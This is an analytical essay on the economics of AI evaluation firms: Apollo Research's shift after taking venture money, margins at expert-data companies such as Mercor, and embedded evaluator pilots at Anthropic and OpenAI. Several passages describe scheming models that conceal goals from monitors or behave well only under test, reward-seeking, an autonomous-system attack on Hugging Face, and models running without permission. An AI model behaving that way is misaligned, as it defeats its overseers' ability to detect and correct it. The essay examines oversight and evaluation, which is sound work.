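By a simple count, Apollo Research has completed more assessments since it converted. It lists six entries for AI companies' system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, between January and 9 July 2026. It completed five assessments in that period, because it did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It had completed three by the same date in 2025, and seven by the end of that year. Four of the five in 2026 were for OpenAI models, so the increase may largely reflect how quickly OpenAI was releasing them. The count is also a poor measure of depth, since the entry for GPT-4.5 covers 6 evaluations and the one for GPT-5 covers 26.

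Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) calls evaluation campaigns central to the company's research agenda, and Apollo was recruiting people to run them, even though the update describes evaluations as "now our second priority". The first priority is what the company calls the science of scheming, which is research into how scheming arises and whether larger-scale training will make it worse. Apollo puts this first because, it says, tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do.

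Basic research with no obvious paying customer has replaced evaluations as Apollo's top priority. If investors were diverting the company, one would expect evaluations to have lost out to Watcher instead. A paper Apollo published in July found that reinforcement learning in real model development increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward.

The monitoring team has also produced research. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* features four pieces published between May and July 2026. One compares 16 language models as monitors of coding agents. Another describes red-teaming "auto mode", the Anthropic system that decides whether the company's coding agent may take its next action. That project is some of the best evidence for Hobbhahn's view, because Apollo used expertise closely related to its product to test a frontier lab's safeguard.

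Apollo might have moved into monitoring even without investors. In its December 2024 update, Apollo already planned to design and test ways of controlling scheming models, starting around the second quarter of 2025, and to automate more of its evaluation work. The timing doesn't rule out commercial influence, though, because Apollo had publicly discussed a possible conversion since 2023.

In 2024, interpretability was a major research area at Apollo, with a team developing a new method and looking for signs of deception inside models. The May 2026 update has sections on scheming, monitoring and governance, but none on interpretability. If Apollo no longer has that team, it has lost one route to in-depth evaluation, although neither update links the change to the product or to investors.

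Apollo Research has grown considerably, but it is hard to tell which work gained the most people. A July 2026 copy of its About page lists 37 staff, 27 of them with the title "member of technical staff", which could describe a researcher who studies scheming or a product engineer. Some of the growth since 2024 came before the conversion. Apollo has advertised for researchers to study scheming, and for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a security engineer and a customer-facing engineer to work on Watcher, but these adverts are weaker evidence of whom it hired than of whom it wanted.

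The clearest recent commitment to in-depth work came in November, when Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six staff, about a sixth of the July headcount, would spend four months working inside OpenAI. However, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

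Apollo's description of itself is much weaker evidence, because a change in wording doesn't show how much time its staff spend testing models. The July About page gives its mission as "safe and secure AI development and deployment", and by September "safe and secure" had become "secure". The edit could be stylistic, or, as a sceptic might see it, an appeal to the corporate security teams that might buy Watcher. But the July page already said that Apollo's goal was "to secure frontier AI systems" and put scheming among the most dangerous risks.

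### Following the money

Even if Apollo is doing more evaluation than before, revenue from Watcher may not be paying for it. With 100 customers, the hypothetical platform in the first section could not cover its engineers' pay. With 200, it would have $3.4 million left over, enough to hire ten evaluators at $200,000 each and leave $1.4 million for sales staff and other overheads. A young product may therefore need investors' money for years before it can support anything else, while clients and donors pay for the tests.

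Apollo could show whether this has changed by publishing its evaluation spending each year, broken down by how much came from lab fees, grants, investors and Watcher's profits. Staff counts by team, compared with a January 2026 baseline, would also help. The About page already lets visitors filter staff by team, so the current figures should be easy to produce. The view would be supported if evaluation spending grew faster than lab fees and grants, and Watcher's profits made up the difference.

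Hobbhahn's claim about learning needs different evidence. Apollo could describe a failure first found at a Watcher customer that later became a test for frontier models, or show that a monitor built for customers also catches deliberate concealment. If Apollo kept its evaluators on long projects during a bad year for Watcher's sales, that would suggest the mission was protected, whereas moving them to rescue the product would mean that evaluation was subsidizing Watcher.

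## The view that low margins no longer deter investors

Several venture firms have publicly told founders not to worry about margins. If they invest accordingly, a testing firm could raise money on a plan to hire more testers, without needing a product like Watcher. That would weaken the claim that investors pull testing firms away from in-depth work, which depends on investors disliking low gross margins.

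### Three essays in defence of low margins

Bain Capital Ventures published *Gross Margin is a BS Metric* around autumn 2024. It argues that an ordinary software company's gross margin stays roughly constant as it grows, so an early figure is a good guide to later ones. But at a company that builds AI applications, the margin can rise quickly because computing keeps getting cheaper. In December 2023, competing hosts cut the price of running one open model from $2 to 24 cents per million tokens (word fragments) within days. Bain calculates that such a cut could lift a company's gross margin from 60% to 78%.

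Bain also defends paying people to do part of the work. If AI alone can deliver a product, competitors can probably copy it, whereas people who catch edge cases or build unusual datasets make a company harder to imitate. One of its examples is EvenUp, whose staff organize injury claim files so that AI can draft legal demand letters. They work inside the company's own software, which lets engineers see what they do and gradually automate it. This defence depends on the two conditions described earlier, unique data and a falling need for human work, and a company that fails the second is just "part-technology, part-services".

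Bain also argues that investors are eager to fund companies they consider likely AI winners, so those companies can charge low prices to gain customers and improve their margins later. Bain advises founders to "Cry BS!" if a board member pushes for a higher margin too soon.

a16z, as Andreessen Horowitz calls itself, published *Questioning margins is a boring cliche* in about August 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5. It points out that critics once made the same complaint about Amazon, Netflix and Uber. An AI application company with thin margins can limit its heaviest users or send easy requests to cheaper models, and a16z estimates that the cost of running models had fallen somewhere between 10-fold and more than 100-fold in 18 months. It would rather judge a company by whether customers stay and spend more.

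The list of famous companies is weak evidence, since a16z had little reason to list the low-margin companies that failed. a16z also accepts that businesses with "systemically low" margins should be valued accordingly, which matters a great deal for testing firms. It argues that low margins at AI application companies are often temporary.

Foundation Capital is attracted by the amount businesses spend on labour, as it explains in *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* (probably 2025). Businesses spend about $200 billion a year on subscription software but $4.6 trillion on salaries and outsourced services, and a start-up whose AI does the work itself can compete for the larger sum. To make the AI reliable, the start-up sends engineers to sit with a client's staff and learn their unwritten rules, a process similar to a HackerOne workshop. The engineers then turn what they build into parts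 that other clients can use. After one team packaged a database tool it had made for a healthcare client, later deployments took 70% less time.

A testing firm that saved 70% of its testers' time on the hypothetical $200,000 engagement would raise its gross margin from 35% to about 73%, close to that of the platform. Such savings would be unusual for a testing firm, because each client has its own fears about its own system, whereas many clients use the same kind of database. The firm would also have to choose between keeping the 17 spare tester-weeks as profit and using them to search for stranger failures. Foundation Capital treats such savings as a competitive advantage and has no reason to consider how they affect the depth of a test.

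All three venture firms own stakes in start-ups and profit when other investors value those start-ups highly. They also compete for founders, who presumably prefer investors who don't press them about margins. The prices investors have paid for labour-heavy companies are better evidence than their published views.

A more basic problem with applying these essays to testing firms is that most of their optimism concerns the price of computing. Testing firms also pay for experts such as doctors, whose hourly rates do not fall 90% in a few days. The invented expert-data firm in the first section spends only $5 of every $100 on computing, so the price cut that raises the margin of Bain's application company from 60% to 78% would raise this firm's only from 30% to about 34%.

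### How much Mercor keeps

Expert-data companies sell human labour on a large scale, so they are a good test of whether investors tolerate businesses that depend on it. Weinberg and Hornstein report from financial documents that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the 2026 figure, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

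If contractors received the 60–70% share given in Sacra's *Mercor*, they would have earned $368 million to $430 million in those six months, leaving Mercor with net revenue of $184 million to $246 million. This roughly agrees with a separate disclosure in *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese account of the company, that Mercor was paying contractors more than $14 million a week in May, which comes to at least $364 million over half a year.

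The 30–40% that remains after Mercor pays its contractors is an upper bound on its gross margin. Mercor also has to check contractors' identities, process their payments and run the AI systems that interview them, and any of these costs that count as cost of revenue lower the margin further.

The reported margin is surprisingly close to that limit. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts Mercor's gross margin at about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026, and contractors' share of revenue at about two-thirds. If that share is exactly two-thirds, Mercor's cost of revenue can include almost nothing else, but the figure is rounded, so there may be room for a few points of other costs.

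Computing could be a large part of what is missing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Sacra counts more than 400 full-time employees. If they earn an average of $200,000, which is only a guess, Mercor spends about $80 million a year on salaries and $240 million on running models. The $240 million is 8% of the $3 billion in annualized gross revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) that Sacra estimates for October 2026. Mercor's staff may use much of this computing for research or office work, which would not belong in cost of revenue. But if all of it went into delivering orders and Mercor had left it out, including it would lower a 33% gross margin to 25%.

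### What investors paid for

Investors have paid high prices for Mercor anyway. It raised $350 million at a $10 billion valuation in October 2025 and announced another $750 million at $20 billion in November 2026. The table compares those valuations with revenue, and Mercor with two other companies that supply people to AI developers. The figures come from Sacra, Kim's (2026) Contrary Research profile, *Mercor*, and Weinberg and Huang's *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*.

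| Company and date | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, February 2025 | $2 billion | $75 million, annualized | 27 |
| Mercor, October 2025 | $10 billion | $450 million, annualized | 22 |
| Mercor, November 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion, annualized estimate | 6.7 |
| Turing, March 2025 | $2.2 billion | about $300 million, annualized | 7.3 |
| Scale AI, early 2025 | about $25 billion | about $870 million in 2024 | 29 |

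At a 33% margin, $3 billion of gross revenue gives Mercor about $1 billion of gross profit, so investors valued Mercor at about 20 times gross profit in November. The averages quoted earlier put listed software companies at about 16 times gross profit and listed services companies at about 7.6 times, so investors did not price Mercor like an ordinary services company.

Mercor's low margin seems to have reduced the price investors paid without preventing the deal, which is roughly what one would expect from a16z's concession. If Mercor had the same revenue with a 75% margin and investors still paid 20 times gross profit, it would be worth about $45 billion.

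Growth probably explains why the price was still so high. Mercor's annualized revenue rose more than sixfold in the year between the two rounds. A comparison with Turing, which finds software developers for AI companies, also suggests that investors were paying for growth. Mercor and Turing raised money within weeks of each other in early 2025. Turing was profitable and had four times Mercor's revenue, but investors paid almost four times as much for each dollar of Mercor's revenue, which had more than doubled since December. This is weak evidence because it covers only two companies, and they differ in other ways.

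Fast growth can quickly make up for a low margin. If the invented testing firm, with $1.4 million of gross profit, triples each year while the platform, with $3 million, grows by half each year, the testing firm will have $12.6 million after two years and the platform $6.75 million. But the testing firm must go from ten testers to 90 to grow that much, so an investor who accepts low margins still has to believe that it can hire them.

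Mercor also promised investors a higher margin, forecasting 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030, when it expected gross revenue of nearly $69 billion. Foundation-model makers would supply less than a third of that revenue, and very large companies in other industries more than half. A margin target in a funding pitch was listed earlier as a sign that investors pull firms towards software. This round is therefore evidence for both sides, since investors accepted a services margin today but were promised one closer to that of a software company.

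The forecast would require revenue about 190 times that of 2025. Even if it came true, Mercor would still spend $30 billion a year on delivery. Human work could become a smaller share of the business and still employ far more people. Part of the improvement might come from reusable RL environments. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

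A firm can also raise its margin by paying people less, so a higher margin does not prove that Bain's second condition holds. 周 describes a project on Meta's short videos that ended suddenly in November 2025, after its work chat had grown to more than 5,000 members. Contractors told Forbes that they had earned $21 an hour and then received invitations to another project at $16. Mercor disputed the reporting, and Foody later said that recruits had known the work was temporary.

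The headline valuation has some further weaknesses as evidence. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the November round included a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares, and that Mercor has not said how much of the money was new capital. Some of the investors also have reasons to invest other than a financial return. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* describes Nvidia as a customer that uses Mercor to help develop its open models. Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom then all joined the round.

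### Scale AI, Surge AI and Innodata

Scale AI had told prospective investors that its 2024 revenue would pass $1 billion, but it reached only about $870 million, and the company missed its profit target too. Early employees were still about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $25 billion, up about 80% in a year. This price is weak evidence that investors tolerate labour-heavy businesses, because the sale was worth only about $150 million, or 0.6% of the company. Most of the buyers also already owned shares, so a high price raised the value of their existing stakes.

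In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which implies a value of about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab. Meta was therefore paying both for access to a supplier and to hire its founder, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the price was for the data business. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, then stopped working with Scale.

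Surge AI sells similar work to several of the same customers and has grown without venture capital. Kim reports that it has been profitable since it was founded in 2020 and that its revenue passed $1.2 billion in 2024. Scale, which had raised $1.6 billion from investors, had about $330 million less revenue that year. Surge's growth shows that a company selling skilled human work can become very large on revenue from its customers, but it doesn't show what investors think of low margins, because Surge did not need their money.

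A company with a low gross margin can still make a profit. Mercor had only 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India when its annualized revenue reached $50 million, and Sacra reports that the company made a $6 million profit in the first half of 2025. Mercor incurs most of its labour costs only after a customer places an order, so it needs less capital than its revenue might suggest.

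Innodata, a Nasdaq-listed company, prepares training data for large technology companies. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was 58% higher than a year earlier, and Innodata (2026) put its adjusted gross margin at 49%. Third-quarter revenue was $95.6 million, up 53%, according to Trader-Zeitung's *Präzisionsdaten für die Robotik! Innodatas Sprung in die physische Intelligenz!* (2026). Innodata's first-quarter release, *Revenue Up 54% Year-Over-Year, Beats Consensus by 18%*, reported that the company had no appreciable debt and had not drawn on its bank credit.

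The 49% is an "adjusted" gross margin, which the company defines itself and US accounting standards do not, and auditors do not audit quarterly results as they do annual accounts. Even so, it is well above Mercor's margin, which suggests that a company selling human work can have a margin higher than about a third. The two companies may sell different mixes of labour and software, or one may hire where wages are lower.

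Innodata, a listed company, faces a securities class action from shareholders. Faruqi & Faruqi's *INOD CLASS ACTION ANNOUNCEMENT* (2026), a law firm's notice of 4 December, reminds investors of a February 2027 deadline in the case. Law firms publish such notices to find clients, and the lawsuit does not establish that Innodata did anything wrong.

Appen, an older data-labelling company listed in Australia, had many of the same kinds of customers before the newer firms grew. Kim describes it as a commodity platform that can supply volume but lacks expertise. If that is right, investors and customers are paying for experts who are hard to find, rather than for human labour in general. A company can lose that advantage as models improve or rivals recruit the same people.

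### When a large customer leaves

These companies depend on very few customers. Innodata's largest customer accounted for 56% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Innodata (INOD) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). Mercor has lost work from Meta, which paused its projects with Mercor after hackers compromised the company's systems in March 2026 and had not resumed them by July. Labs can also bring the work in-house. 周 describes an arrangement in which Mercor recruits the experts, while clients keep control of their data, use their own platform and can even deal with the experts directly. This may keep customers who would otherwise leave, but it also gives them much of what they would need to manage without Mercor.

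Selling to new customers can upset existing ones. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rivals, Scale AI and Micro1, criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics compete with Mercor, but the labs that supply most of its revenue might share their concern.

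Investors doubled Mercor's valuation despite the breach and its customer concentration. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) pointed to the breach and the company's use of gross revenue in July, when Mercor said it already had at least one offer at $20 billion. Investors may have stayed calm partly because Mercor's largest cost, contractor pay, stops when a customer leaves. Its contractors mostly work part-time. They earn $14 million a week in total, which is about $470 for each of the 30,000 active contractors, or less than a day's pay at $85 an hour.

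A testing firm with salaried specialists is much worse off. Suppose the invented firm with ten testers and 20 engagements a year loses a client that bought five of them. Revenue falls by a quarter, from $4 million to $3 million, but the firm still has to pay all ten testers. Its gross profit falls by almost two-thirds, from $1.4 million to about $510,000, and its margin falls from 35% to 17%. An expert-data firm that lost a quarter of its revenue would lose only about a quarter of its gross profit, because it would stop paying the contractors. An investor would be right to treat the two firms differently even if they had identical margins in a good year.

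A testing firm could use freelancers too, as HackerOne does, but they are less suited to research on deceptive models. A tester may need months to learn the methods, and a lab may not want to give sensitive access to someone who will soon be working elsewhere.

### Whether red-teaming could attract the same money

Labs already buy some red-teaming from expert-data companies. Kim lists red-teaming among the tasks for which labs need outside specialists, along with judging models' answers and building RL environments. An expert-data company can therefore take on a red-teaming project without needing to persuade investors that red-teaming alone is a large market.

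A firm that sells only red-teaming and evaluation has a harder case to make. If ten frontier developers each bought six audits a year at Brundage and colleagues' rough price of $1 million per audit, the whole market would be worth $60 million a year. At a 35% margin and Mercor's multiple of 20 times gross profit, a company that won every contract would be worth $420 million. The hypothetical fund in the first section needed one company worth $2.1 billion, and a company would have to sell 300 such audits a year to reach that value. Mercor alone collected enough from foundation-model makers in six months to pay for 559 audits.

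The gap is probably not just a matter of time. A lab that buys more good training data gets a better model to sell, and then wants harder data for the next one. A second audit of the same model may find something important, but it is usually worth less to the lab than the first, and a serious finding may delay a release. New regulations or demands from insurers could make labs buy many more audits, but higher margins at the audit firms would not.

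Ordinary companies are a larger market, and Mercor is some evidence that investors will fund custom tests for them. Its gross margin is about a third, and its custom evaluation work is paid for partly with venture capital. Riley reports that it builds a separate benchmark for each enterprise customer, based on that company's own standards. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, expects such customers to become more important as open models improve.

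But these tests mostly measure whether an agent can do a job well, and Mercor also sells the training meant to improve the results. Sacra reports that a model trained on Mercor's data came first on the corporate law part of Mercor's own benchmark. The data may well have improved the model's legal work, but it may also have improved its performance on the kind of task that Mercor's experts write, and a customer would need someone else's test to tell the difference.

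A red-teaming firm that wants to raise money on Mercor's scale therefore has a good reason to sell training data or environments, as Patronus AI did when it moved from evaluation into RL environments. Even if the firm's investors accepted a 35% margin, they would still want a market large enough to repay them, and pursuing that market could draw the firm's specialists away from testing just as building a software product would.

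## The view that in-depth evaluation should not depend on venture capital

Even investors who accept low margins want a large market, and the most thorough evaluation may never have one. The people with the most to gain from an early warning about a dangerous model mostly have no connection to the lab that built it, and they can't order a test. The lab can, but it would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, and a bad result could delay a release. People benefit from a public good whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. On this view, in-depth evaluation is a public good and shouldn't be expected to earn software margins or grow like a start-up.

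Better marketing probably wouldn't make in-depth evaluation much easier to sell. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers whether evaluators could win labs over by offering useful debugging, such as spotting a broken reward model a few days early. Apollo is sceptical, because labs already look for faults that make their products worse and know their own systems better than any outsider. Outside evaluators matter most for faults that labs have less reason to look for, so the tests with the greatest public value may be the hardest to sell. Apollo hopes to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it has an interest in promoting them, but it had no commercial reason to play down their appeal to buyers.

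Evaluators also need independence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A start-up that has promised to triple its sales but has only a few labs to sell to would struggle to meet that standard. If half its revenue came from one lab, it could lose both that client and its next funding round over a damaging report.

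Frontier labs are probably too small a market to interest a venture fund, but they could easily afford in-depth evaluation. If ten labs each hosted six evaluators all year, those 60 people would cost about $23 million at the hypothetical testing firm's rates. That is about 2% of foundation-model makers' annualized spending with Mercor in the first half of 2026.

### What a test of the finished model misses

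Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that a lab is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught failures like this year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. (OpenAI has given outsiders some early checkpoints since GPT-4, but still as part of testing before a release.)

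Some of the worst outcomes could happen inside a lab months before the public sees a model. A misaligned model might start running without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. An evaluator with access only to the model can't check any of this. A model that recognizes a test may also behave well only during the test.

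Apollo's July paper explains what evaluators might learn by examining a model before training ends. A scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids visibly bad actions and nobody can make sense of its reasoning. Halfway through training, one of those conditions may not hold yet. For example, the model might write in its reasoning that it is pleasing its grader for now to keep some other goal. If the lab responds by training it on nicer-looking reasoning, the model could stop writing this but still have the goal.

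Apollo Research suggests starting with tests of intermediate checkpoints. With more access, evaluators could read the training data and check whether the lab had repeatedly rewarded scheming, which a staged test cannot establish. They could also review the lab's record of what it changed during training and why. Each fix may be sensible, but a lab that repeatedly corrects bad-looking behavior can end up training the model to appear well behaved.

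Part of this work could become a product. In one version Apollo describes, the evaluator sends the lab a fixed set of tests to run itself. But Apollo considers direct access strictly more useful, because evaluators can then follow up on what they find. The assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. It is much less clear whether they would work. Apollo is "very uncertain" that scheming is easier to detect during training, although it thinks this likely, and nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge on which to test the methods.

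### METR at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving this kind of access to a team from METR. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks.

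Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Three weeks later, METR published two reports based on extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where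 it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, using private company figures that it could not have obtained by questioning a finished model.

The public, however, must take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. For its pilot with four labs earlier that year, METR had reported that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Two exercises are too few to show a trend, but the difference makes sense because more of what evaluators learn is a trade secret when they have deeper access to a lab.

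### Four agreements at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The November pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower.

METR has the most open-ended assignment. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Two researchers with deep access, one of them from METR, had already spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

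Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send a complete version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

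Apollo's six evaluators will examine whether a model might undermine its developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. EconoTimes reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

Goodfire, a venture-backed company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

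Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. These limits could leave failures undiscovered, because a passing remark from an engineer may reveal a problem that the evaluators would never have asked about. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

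Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the lab's own oversight is poor.

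Even with these limits, the pilot allows far more skilled time than most outside tests have had. Six people working for four months is about 104 person-weeks, more than four times as much as in the hypothetical $200,000 engagement.

### Who pays for the labour

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and temporary workspace. METR said in 2025 that it also refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. If that still holds, METR's donors pay the six people at Anthropic. At the invented firm's rate of $4,500 per person per week, a team of that size would cost about $1.4 million a year.

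Apollo generally charges market rates. At the invented firm's prices, Apollo's 104 weeks at OpenAI would cost $468,000 in wages and sell for about $870,000. That sale price is close to Brundage and colleagues' rough figure of $1 million for a long audit with deep access.

Donor-funded evaluation makes it harder for commercial firms to sell evaluations to labs. A lab that can host a nonprofit's team for the price of some desks and computing has little financial reason to pay a commercial evaluator $870,000. It is also odd for charities to cover the evaluators' wages when the labs can easily afford them. The usual defence of donor funding is that an evaluator that needs a lab's fees may soften its findings. But if donors pay, the amount of in-depth evaluation depends on how much they give.

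### Investors, donors and permission

Two of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo and Goodfire, have venture investors, so venture money does not keep a company out of this work. Nor has it stopped Apollo from publicly criticizing the terms set by one of its most important clients. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. That could reflect a sense of mission or a hope of being worth even more later.

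These examples show that investor-backed firms can do in-depth evaluation, but they don't refute the more modest claim that such evaluation shouldn't depend on investors. Apollo has been selling its product for less than a year, and nobody knows whether its backers would keep paying for four-month assessments if the product failed. Goodfire's assignment is also the one most useful to OpenAI's own engineers, so one would expect a market to pay for it.

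Staffing is a more serious problem for nonprofits. Apollo lost candidates to industry salaries when it was a nonprofit, and nonprofits have no shares to offer. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because METR has too few people. The work may not need many people, as the 60-person example suggests, but they must understand how frontier models are trained, and most people who understand this have worked at a lab or know someone who works at one. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties would remain if METR's funding source changed, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

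Donors can distort evaluation too. A foundation worried about human extinction may pay for tests of scheming and ignore chatbots that harm children, and a donor who hopes for an alarming result could bias a test just as a client who hopes for a reassuring one could. The best reply is that donors do not need their money back, so they can pay for the same slow, unprofitable test every year. An evaluator with several donors can also keep operating if it loses one.

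None of these funding sources gives an evaluator the right to enter a lab. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But Gyges points out that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company can't revoke, which undermines the comparison with bank examiners, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. For now, an evaluator's main protection is the right to say publicly what it was not allowed to see. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to its pilot.

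Donor funding makes that right easier to use, because an evaluator that receives no fees from a lab loses no revenue by criticizing it. The evaluator could still lose its access to the lab, and an embedded evaluator can do very little without that access. Apollo, which has investors, and Transluce, a nonprofit, have both promised to report on the limits OpenAI set, which will soon allow a small comparison. If Apollo's account is as blunt as Transluce's, it will be hard to argue that Apollo's investors have made it more cautious.

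## What testing firms did after raising venture money

Apollo Research has kept testing frontier models since it took venture money, but that is one company over less than a year. Among seven other firms, several changed what they sold after taking investment, as critics of venture capital would expect. There is much less evidence that they did so because of low gross margins, and the last change one firm made before it was sold was to work that needs more people.

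| Firm | What it sold first | Venture money | What it sold later | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haize Labs | Automated red-teaming | $12.5 million seed round in 2024 | A testing and monitoring platform, then custom AI agents | Sold to Beacon, a buyer of small software companies, in September 2026 |
| Patronus AI | Evaluation software | $70 million in total | RL environments | Independent; raised $50 million of its total in June 2026 |
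| Promptfoo | A free, open-source testing tool | $23.4 million in total | The free tool plus a paid platform | OpenAI announced the purchase in March 2026 |
| Dreadnode | Security testing of AI systems | Amount not reported with the sale | A platform with more than 100 attack methods | CrowdStrike agreed to buy it in November 2026 for a reported $95 million |
| Fiddler AI | Monitoring and explanation of AI models | Amount not reported with the sale | The same for AI agents, plus tests before launch | CrowdStrike agreed to buy it in November 2026 for a reported $400 million |
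| Alice, formerly ActiveFence | Detection of harmful online content | $140 million in August 2026 alone | Testing and protection of AI systems | Independent |
| Irregular | Security tests of frontier models | $80 million in 2025 | Much the same | Independent and still testing for labs |

Most of the firms in this table sold software from the start, so there are few clear examples of the change that critics worry about most, a move from paid human testers to a software platform.

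### Haize Labs

Haize Labs automated its red-teaming from the beginning. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a jobs-website profile that collects news about the company, records a $12.5 million seed round in 2024, led by the venture firm General Catalyst, and a reported valuation of $100 million when Haize was seven months old. *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Air Canada, Deloitte and Epic Games among Haize's clients.

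By May 2025 Haize Labs (2025) was advertising an "end-to-end platform" on its website. Customers could set up AI judges to grade their system's outputs, attack the system automatically, monitor it in use and then strengthen it. Up to this point the company fits the critics' account fairly well, except that it had no large team of human testers to replace.

Haize Labs' next change doesn't fit a preference for software margins. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*, a conference organizer's profile from August 2026, describes a company that builds AI agents for large businesses. Haize's staff audited a customer's data, developed the agent, compared its work with that of human experts on unseen examples, and taught the customer's team to maintain it. Software did some of this, but every new customer also needed skilled people. A company aiming mainly for software margins would have had little reason to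 take on such work. Haize may have done so because customers preferred a working agent to a list of faults, or because its platform was selling slowly. It has not published the revenue figures that would help decide between these explanations.

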